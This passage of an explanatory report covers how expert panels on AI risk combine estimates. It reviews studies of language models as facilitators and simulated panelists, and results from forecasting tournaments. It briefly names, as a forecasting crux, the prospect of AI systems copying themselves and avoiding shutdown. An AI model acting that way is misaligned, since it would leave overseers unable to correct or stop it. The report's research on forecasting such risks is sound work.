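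The formula is optimal only if people judge independently and their confidence is accurate. It starts from even odds and multiplies by each person's odds, so it can go badly wrong on a question like the panel's. All five members think a treaty is less likely than not, with confidence from 70% to 95%. Weighted voting would combine their estimates into a 0.02% chance of a treaty, because even Chloe's 30%, which she meant as encouraging, counts as evidence against a treaty.

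### The surprisingly popular answer

Many members of a group can be confident and wrong while a few know better. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find such a minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The group then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" method is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's most famous city, and expect 90% of people to say yes. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong, so they expect 85% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 85%, or 89%. Only 80% say yes, so "no" is more common than predicted. The method therefore selects "no", which is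 correct.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) explains why this works. Suppose 95% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it were, and 80% say so when it isn't. Nobody is completely sure which case is real, so everyone predicts a yes vote between 80% and 95%. The actual vote of 80% is below the average prediction, which shows that the answer is no. With a large enough crowd, the method is certain to find the right answer, even when most people are wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single answers to rankings of several options.

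Prelec's team tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions. The method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting and about a quarter fewer than confidence-weighted voting. All these questions had answers that some participants could know.

Five panel members are too few for the method, because one vote is 20% of the total and a single eccentric could make an answer surprisingly popular. The guarantee also assumes that people understand how opinion would divide if each answer were true. A wrong idea that is spreading through one part of a field without the rest noticing will also be more popular than predicted. In the hidden profile with eighteen facts, Chloe, Dev and Eli would all vote for the worse strategy and expect the others to agree, so there would be no surprise to detect.

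Asking participants to predict each other's answers is still an easy way to find out which answers to follow up. If Eli writes "I think governments would admit inspectors, and I expect everyone else to say they wouldn't", the chair should ask what he knows that they don't.

### Whether short-run skill carries over

Performance weights for AI strategy require test questions, and ones that resemble the real question are hard to find. Questions about the next model's test scores or the next vote at the United Nations resolve within months. The panel's own question resolves at the end of 2030, and "Should AI safety groups support the convention?" will never resolve. Even resolved long-range forecasts can be hard to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 is easy to check, but somebody has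 to decide what counts as fulfilling a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000.

The best evidence about long horizons is fairly encouraging. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, and their lead was larger over longer periods. In the 25-year forecasts, specialists gave a randomly chosen case where proliferation happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen case where it did not 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage at predicting changes to national borders.

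Tetlock and colleagues suspect that most of the questions were easy and that the forecasters may have been unusually good. Few countries were ever likely to build a bomb, and a specialist in 1988 could probably have named them. The comparison also doesn't show that people with good short-run scores did better in the long run, because it sorted them by speciality. Skill from knowing how a slow process works may well last for decades, while skill from following the news closely may be useless after a year.

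AI strategy needs both, and the field changes faster than nuclear proliferation did. People who disagree may also have similar short-run scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, in the largest forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks, domain experts and skilled generalist forecasters were about equally accurate on questions that resolved within three years, although the experts were far more worried about AI in the long run.

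A panel can use short-run scores without fully trusting them by averaging the score-weighted estimate with the equal-weight one. Suppose Dev gets 50% of the weight based on test questions, Chloe 30%, Eli 20%, and Ana and Ben none. The panel's estimate is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 25%, or 24%. If the members think there is an even chance that this skill carries over to 2030, they should average 24% with the equal-weight figure of 18%. The result is 21%, only three points higher than with equal weights.

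Test questions do not have to be about the future. The analyst can ask how many months particular treaties took to come into force, or how many inspections an agency carried out in a given year, as long as nobody on the panel remembers the answers. The answers can be checked at once, and the questions are close to what Chloe and Dev need to judge. They should cover unrelated events, because a panelist could get ten questions about AI progress wrong if progress speeds up. Testing is worth a day's work for a panel that will meet repeatedly or has to estimate quantities. For a single probability, a plain mean is nearly as good, and it avoids having to tell a famous founder that her estimate gets no weight.

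### What to publish

The panel should publish every member's estimate, as IDEA groups do, along with the reasons, because "18%" alone could hide a deep split, in which the mean may be far from what any member believes. More discussion may not resolve the split. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading people, hardly changed either side's estimates of long-run risks.

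For quantities, experts' ranges are more useful than a list of their best guesses. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number forecasts had so many extreme errors that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to the truth. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Their best guesses averaged 533, while the middle of their combined distributions was close to 200.

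The panel could publish something like this:

Five members privately put the chance at 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%, which average 18%. The lowest estimate is based on ministers' objections to foreign inspectors. The three highest are based on how fast a two-country treaty can take effect, what inspectors could detect, and an existing legal definition of a restricted chip. A public offer of inspections by either government would raise most of these estimates.

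The report should list the estimates without names, or many readers will skip to Ana's. It should say enough about where each reason came from for readers to judge it, such as "from a member who has spoken to two of the ministers". If members revised their estimates after the discussion, the report should include both sets.

All four averages are above 10%, so a foundation with a 10% threshold has grounds to fund the inspection research, though Ana's estimate alone would be a reason not to. Before committing the money, the foundation should find out whether the ministers meant what they told her.

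## Using language models as facilitators or panel members

A panel like Ana's needs a facilitator to collect the sheets, draw out quiet members and keep track of the facts. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could do some of that work. It could also give its own estimate, like a sixth member. The two uses need separate evidence because only a panel member has to know about treaties to be useful.

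### Models as facilitators

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers use text chat to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Everyone saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member had two more that nobody else had. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing their facts.

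In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each new message, it scored how much each of three moves would help: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing against an option the group was settling on too quickly. If a move scored above 70 out of 100, the model wrote the message. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not steer anyone towards the right answer. Some groups saw its messages in the shared chat, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

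All three members voted for the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%), and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from slightly higher odds of success to odds about six times as high.

Groups with the shared facilitator brought out an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, a difference that could be chance, but they repeated facts everyone already knew about half as often. Members' word counts were similarly unequal in all three conditions, so the prompts did not make quiet people talk as much as the others.

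Groups with a facilitator also sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, and were much more likely to vote unanimously. The experiment counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so part of the gain may come from persuading the last person who disagreed. Pressure to agree would suit a hiring committee, but not a panel that wants five separate estimates.

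An earlier model facilitator did not improve decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. Groups had no help, a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator, posting every 90 seconds. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

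Alsobay's team added up the good and bad points that each group had mentioned, and the total favoured the best city in 63% of the groups with the model. Most groups still chose the city that everyone had preferred at the start, much as Faulmüller's students kept to their first choices after reading all the facts.

Both experiments found that a model can bring out more facts without making the task feel harder, but their results differ on whether decisions improve. Members of Córdova's groups started out preferring different options, which helped groups in several earlier experiments, while Alsobay's all started out preferring the same wrong one. Córdova's facilitator also argued against early agreement, while Alsobay's mainly drew people out and kept score. The experiments cannot show which difference mattered. Chloe, Dev and Eli's choice between two strategies is more like Alsobay's task,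 because all three start out preferring the worse option, so a model might get them to mention more of their facts and still leave them with the wrong choice.

A model may be most useful where rank makes a human chair timid. A chair who depends on Ana's goodwill may hesitate to cut her off and ask Eli to speak, whereas a model doesn't depend on it. Alsobay's model addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who were untrained volunteers. But nobody has tested whether a model helps in this way in a group with real differences in rank, and Ana could ignore a chatbot more easily than a person.

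### A model with facts of its own

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), 81 student teams chose among four applicants for a pilot's job. Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex that had every fact. The rest had two people and a version of Alex that had only the facts a third person would have had. The researchers told the teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

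Teams with the fully informed Alex made more accurate decisions than the all-human teams. With the partly informed Alex, eight of 28 teams chose the best applicant, about the same rate as the all-human teams (seven of 25). All eight included someone who had preferred that applicant before the discussion. The 28 teams discussed more facts than any others, but they often asked Alex whom to choose, and it named the wrong applicant, as most people with the same facts would have.

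On a strategy panel, any model will be only partly informed, like Alex. It may have been trained on thousands of pages about arms control, but it has no record of Eli's unpublished trial or of what ministers told Ana. Members should therefore ask it for facts they can check, such as how long particular treaties took to come into force, before asking for its judgment.

### Simulated Delphi panels

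In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced everyone in a Delphi study, including the facilitator, with a language model. Five copies of the model, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, receive the same question and evidence. They then go through the usual Delphi rounds, and another copy writes the anonymous feedback. A three-round human study usually takes three to four months, while an operator can repeat a simulated one whenever new evidence arrives.

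Nobody can check most risk estimates, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took three sets of published scores from cybersecurity tests, removed one AI system's score at a time, and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores was off by 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the tests, the estimates no longer tracked the actual scores, so the earlier estimates had depended on knowledge about the systems as well as patterns in the numbers.

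When estimating how much AI would help someone write malware, GPT-5.1's simulated panel was within 5 points of one human panel on average, while two human panels were 16.6 points apart. Agreement was poorer on questions further from known data. For the sea-level rise that melting ice sheets would cause by 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels' middle estimate was about 65 millimetres and the human experts' was 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

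These results support using a simulated panel to fill gaps in a well-documented table, or to find faults in a question before people spend time on it. They give little reason to trust a simulated panel's forecast of whether China and the United States will sign a treaty by 2030, because no table of similar cases exists. Matching a human panel also doesn't prove that a simulated panel is accurate when the humans disagree with each other.

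### Models that give way to rank

Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of deference. In a Columbia University master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted the classic status experiments to test whether models defer too. Two models each rated how positive a film review was, saw the other's rating, and could then revise their own. In one condition, Barkett told one copy of a model that it was the senior expert and team leader, and another copy of the same model that it was a junior trainee.

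Over about 500 reviews, the "junior" copy moved towards its partner's rating 59% of the time and the "senior" copy 24%, a gap of 35 percentage points. When both copies had equal roles, the gap was under 2 points. In a pilot that only described the partners' credentials, the gap was 6 points, which could be chance. The copies seem to have responded mainly to an instruction about whose judgement came first, which is more like following an assigned role than deferring to someone's credentials.

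Barkett concluded that ability differences matter more than status. When GPT-4.1-nano worked with the older and weaker GPT-3.5, the weaker model moved towards its partner about three quarters of the time, whatever rank Barkett gave it. But with equal ranks the stronger model moved just as often, so ability alone did not decide which one gave way. Two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of the same model, which leaves both with more room to move. Status had its clearest effect in these pairs on the stronger model, which moved 76% of the time with equal ranks but only 37% as the senior expert. Telling a model that it is a world authority on treaties may therefore make it revise less when Dev supplies a new fact.

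*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) found smaller effects in longer exchanges. Six models acted out 14 unequal relationships, such as a school principal and a teacher, with one side trying to persuade the other. The persuader succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when playing the superior. With GPT-5, superiors succeeded 18.2% of the time and subordinates 15.7%. Larger models mostly showed smaller gaps. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributed the pattern to models copying the dynamics of human conversation.

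Vijjini's team also tried telling the models not to behave this way. GPT-5's gap fell from 2.5 points to 0.2, but the model also became harder to persuade, with superiors and subordinates each succeeding less than 2% of the time. An instruction that stops a model from deferring to rank may also stop it from responding to arguments, which would make it useless on a panel.

### Groups of models and split information

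The models on a simulated panel could also each start with different facts, in the hope that discussion would combine them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single model with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Larger groups tended to do worse, with groups of three right 51% of the time and groups of seven 2%, though the two sizes worked on different tasks.

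Unlike Alsobay's human groups, the models generally used the facts once they had them. When Li's team made every copy of GPT-4.1 state all its information in the first round, the copies' success rate on 18 of the tasks rose from 4% to 93%. In a test on three tasks where the team only asked the copies to share everything, the success rate was 47%.

Li and colleagues then tried a short procedure that did not require full disclosure. In each of two rounds, every model shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. This raised the accuracy of three models from 4–17% to 73–80%. The procedure closely resembles a round-robin of facts followed by a small premortem. A human panel should not expect so large a gain, because people often resist facts that contradict their first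 choice.

Assigning a dissenter helped less reliably. Telling one of four copies of a model to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) got better results from groups of models by controlling who spoke next. When the discussion became repetitive, their program asked whoever had spoken least for a new fact. When the group grew confident on little new evidence, it asked whoever disagreed most to challenge the leading answer. Across 12 models, this worked better than having the models take turns. A human chair could copy the first rule. Copying the second would mean calling on Ana, whose 5% is furthest from the panel's average of 18%.

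Developers have released more capable models since these experiments. The newer models may share facts better, but Li's team found that neither a model's size nor its reasoning ability reliably predicted how well groups of its copies performed.

If an organiser can write down all the facts, giving them to one model is simpler than staging a discussion among several. But the organiser may not be able to write down the facts that matter most to Ana's panel, because Eli needs permission to share his and Ana's ministers spoke in confidence. The organiser should also check where a facilitator model sends the conversation before anyone mentions these facts.

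### One model behind several estimates

If all five panel members ask the same chatbot about the treaty before writing their private estimates, each estimate may become more accurate even as the panel's average becomes less accurate.

Suppose five panel members and a model make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. If each member gives the model's answer weight w and their own answer weight 1 − w, the variance of one member's resulting error is w² + (1 − w)². The variance of the panel's average error is w² + (1 − w)²/5, because averaging reduces the members' own errors but not the model's error, which they all share.

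| Weight each member gives the model | Variance of one member's error | Variance of the panel's average | Independent people with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 | 5 |
| One sixth | 0.72 | 0.17 | 6 |
| One third | 0.56 | 0.20 | 5 |
| One half | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Four fifths | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

The panel's average is most accurate when everyone gives the model one sixth of the weight, treating it as a sixth member. If everyone gives it more than one third, the average is less accurate than if nobody had consulted the model. A member who gives the model half the weight halves the variance of their own error, so they have good reason to be satisfied, but they cannot see the harm to the panel's average.

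A more accurate model deserves more weight. If its typical error were half the size of a member's, the panel would still gain accuracy as long as each member gave the model less than 89% of the weight. On strategy questions, however, nobody has a track record for estimating the model's accuracy.

Giving a model several personas does little to make its answers independent. In Lorenz and Fritz's test on ransomware, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. So the final answers from a single-model panel may look nearly unanimous even though switching to another company's model would change them by much more than the personas differ. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round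 spread and the disagreement between models.

Different models can make the same mistake. Two panels of five simulated experts, run on models from rival companies, answered a ransomware question that gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000), and asked about the amount. Four experts on each panel started from the product of the two numbers instead, and both panels' answers were too low until Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question.

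### Fluency as a status cue

Groups tend to credit whoever talks most, and a chatbot can easily talk the most. In Alsobay's study, the model wrote roughly 550 words in a ten-minute discussion (about seven messages of 79 words each), while the human facilitators wrote roughly 80 (about nine messages of nine words each). In Lorenz and Fritz's comparison, GPT-5.1's written reasons averaged 736 characters and the human experts' averaged 234.

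A person's hesitation is a clue to how much they know. A model's prose is a weaker clue, because a model can write as smoothly about a minister's private intentions as about the date of a treaty. One participant in Córdova's experiment wrote that the facilitator "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did", although it had no information about the candidates beyond what the group had typed.

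People can also trust a model too little. Zercher's teams tended to mistrust the partly informed Alex, whose facts they needed but could not confirm, even though those facts were accurate. A model's fluency and a panel's suspicion can both distract the panel from checking whether a particular claim is true.

A model can also repeat a high-status person's view without revealing its source. If Ana's staff write the briefing for the panel's chatbot, the chatbot may repeat her 5% forecast in a neutral voice, and members may take this as independent support. The organiser should leave names and existing forecasts out of the model's briefing, as in the members' own briefing. The panel's question also concerns limits on the companies that build the leading models. This doesn't show that their models' answers are slanted, but it is a good reason to ask models from more than one company and to tell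 readers which ones.

### What to record

Members will probably consult chatbots whether or not the panel has an official one, so the private sheet should ask about it. The panel should keep:

- **The model and its instructions.** Note the name, version and date, who set it up, and any persona or rank it received.
- **What it read.** List the documents, and any private facts that members agreed to share with it.
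- **Its first answers.** Keep the estimate it gave before seeing anyone else's, along with answers from a repeat run and from another company's model.
- **Each member's estimate before and after seeing its answer.** Without both, nobody can work out how much weight the model received.
- **A facilitator's messages.** Keep the full log, including private ones, so that a reader can check whether a summary left out Eli's trial.

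Members should write their own estimates before they consult any model. The published report should list the model's estimate separately and leave it out of the average, unless the panel agreed beforehand to include it. If the panel does include it, each model should count as one member, even if it produced fifty expert personas.

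## What structured deliberation on AI risk has shown

Ana's panel is invented, but real groups have argued about AI risk under fixed rules and published their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict events, ran the largest of these exercises. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI could help criminals. Neither organisation set out to study status, so their evidence about it is mostly indirect.

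### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Eighty-nine were *superforecasters*, who had made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or extinction risks in general. The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
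2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams of superforecasters, and experts in teams of experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two sides had to argue with each other.
4. Members read another team's written case and could revise their forecasts again.

The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would soon resolve, but not on extinction by 2100. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, says they used *reciprocal scoring* for distant questions. Each forecaster also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored better the closer they came. Forecasters who cannot know the answer should do well by working out what other careful people would conclude, which ought to mean weighing the same evidence. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

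These were the median forecasts at the end:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months of argument, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues suggest that few people changed their minds because they looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on long-run questions, where their forecasts could not soon be checked. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were, and people who think others share their view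 have less reason to reconsider it.

Participants had simpler explanations for the limited persuasion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then the original reasoning had faded. Another had never had a mind-changing conversation in comment threads and kept wanting to set up a call. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a superforecaster's account, describes feeling as well informed about AI risk as the participating experts, so the writer had little reason to defer to them.

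People who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of the risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. This supports the sceptics only if predicting colleagues' forecasts is a sign of good judgement about AI. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If a panel defers to one member, whoever knows that member's opinion best would get the highest reciprocal score.

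The disagreement mattered less for spending than the table suggests. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI a larger share than any other risk. Superforecasters rated a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, so they presumably thought AI was short of money and staff. A foundation deciding only where to send its next grant could have stopped the argument early.

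How the organisers asked the question may have mattered more than anything the teams wrote. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

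### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Although the two groups were about equally accurate overall, both had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
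|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent evidence, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. They are closer to a single piece of evidence, because one wave of progress in language models produced all four. Even one ratio of 2.2 would move an observer from even odds to 69% confidence that the experts had the better picture of AI progress.

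AI has progressed quickly, as experts expected, but that does not make them right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Different specialists answered the climate questions, but the pattern suggests that experts may tend to expect their own field to move quickly.

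Individual forecasters on either side did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend either.

The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Using one named judge avoids a long argument over definitions, but it means participants were partly forecasting an eminent person's opinion.

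### Eight weeks with the worried and the unworried

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intense format called an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls, and the median worried participant spent 31.

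The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Most of this small convergence came from the worried group, six of whom lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups understood each other well enough to summarise each other's arguments, so more explanation would probably not have helped. The participants looked for *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds the most. The best crux they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about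 21.5 on average.

The institute uses an example to show why even a good crux achieves so little. A worried participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks a certain reassuring event is 20% likely. If the event happens, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The participant could therefore be open to a large change of mind and still expect an 80% chance of moving less than five points.

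The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the median date at which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried group. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics generally did not.

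Either group's initial views may have come from deference to a famous thinker, temperament or professional training, and the project cannot separate these explanations. The institute observed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences, but nobody gave the participants a personality test.

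### The expert panel and the pace of AI

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI researchers, economists, industry professionals, policy staff, superforecasters and members of the public every month since the summer of 2025. Its members write down their forecasts and reasons without having to persuade one another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

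That wave, which closed on 15 September 2025, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* puts the figure for 2030 at 20%. Spread evenly over the period, that would be about 4% for the first year. Live Science reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow.

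Forecasts of AI's progress on longer tasks became outdated almost as quickly. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best model at the start of the survey managed tasks of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

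The same survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Panelists had rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

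Nine months of watching AI improve brought the two groups closer, while months of argument in the two earlier exercises had not. The comparison is loose, because a rating of importance is easier to revise than a probability of extinction, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. But the result fits what the sceptics said in the adversarial collaboration, that they would be persuaded by demonstrations but not by theory.

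Their forecasts of catastrophe also depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 LEAP asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Those figures are close to the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% in the 2022 tournament, which might suggest that the two groups had been imagining different speeds. That can only be part of the explanation, since both sides of the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI this century.

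The following wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely change in either case.

The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct how it reported LEAP's first results. LEAP had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. However, a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. After critics pointed this out, the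 institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Many readers had taken the figure as the probability of rapid progress, but the question measured what panelists expected their colleagues to believe, which is worth knowing in a study of deference.

### IDEA and cyberattacks

SaferAI's exercises were much shorter and closer to what Ana's panel is doing. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop for cybersecurity experts. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create malware for an attack on a large company, if its chance without AI was 25%. They saw five hacking puzzles, one at a time, and imagined that each was the hardest a language model could solve. For each puzzle they spent seven and a half minutes reading and writing a private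 estimate, five minutes discussing everyone's answers, and two and a half minutes revising.

The organisers split the experts into two groups that used the same materials and procedure, and kept people from the same organisation apart. That was a sensible precaution against deference to senior colleagues, though the organisers did not give this as their reason. The published table covers seven experts, two of whom answered only the first two puzzles.

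Discussion usually changed the experts' estimates little. Of the 29 pairs of first and second estimates, 10 were identical and another 12 differed by less than five percentage points. The largest change was on the first puzzle, where one expert went from 75% to 30% after seeing that everybody else was between 25% and 35%. Several experts had interpreted the question differently, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who were later found to have misunderstood it.

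The two groups ended up far apart:

| Final estimates | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest puzzle | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| Fourth puzzle | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Hardest puzzle | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

On the fourth puzzle, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A had settled on the argument that a capable model would help criminals a lot because many of them lack technical skill, while Group B had settled on the argument that real malware is messier than the puzzles. On the last puzzle, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about how realistic it was.

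If the organisers had run only one of the groups, they would have reported an agreed figure near either 72% or 38%. The experiment is too small to show whether the argument, the most persuasive person or the original mix of members caused the difference. But running two small groups is no harder than running one large one, and a difference between their figures would suggest that agreement within a group may come partly from its conversation.

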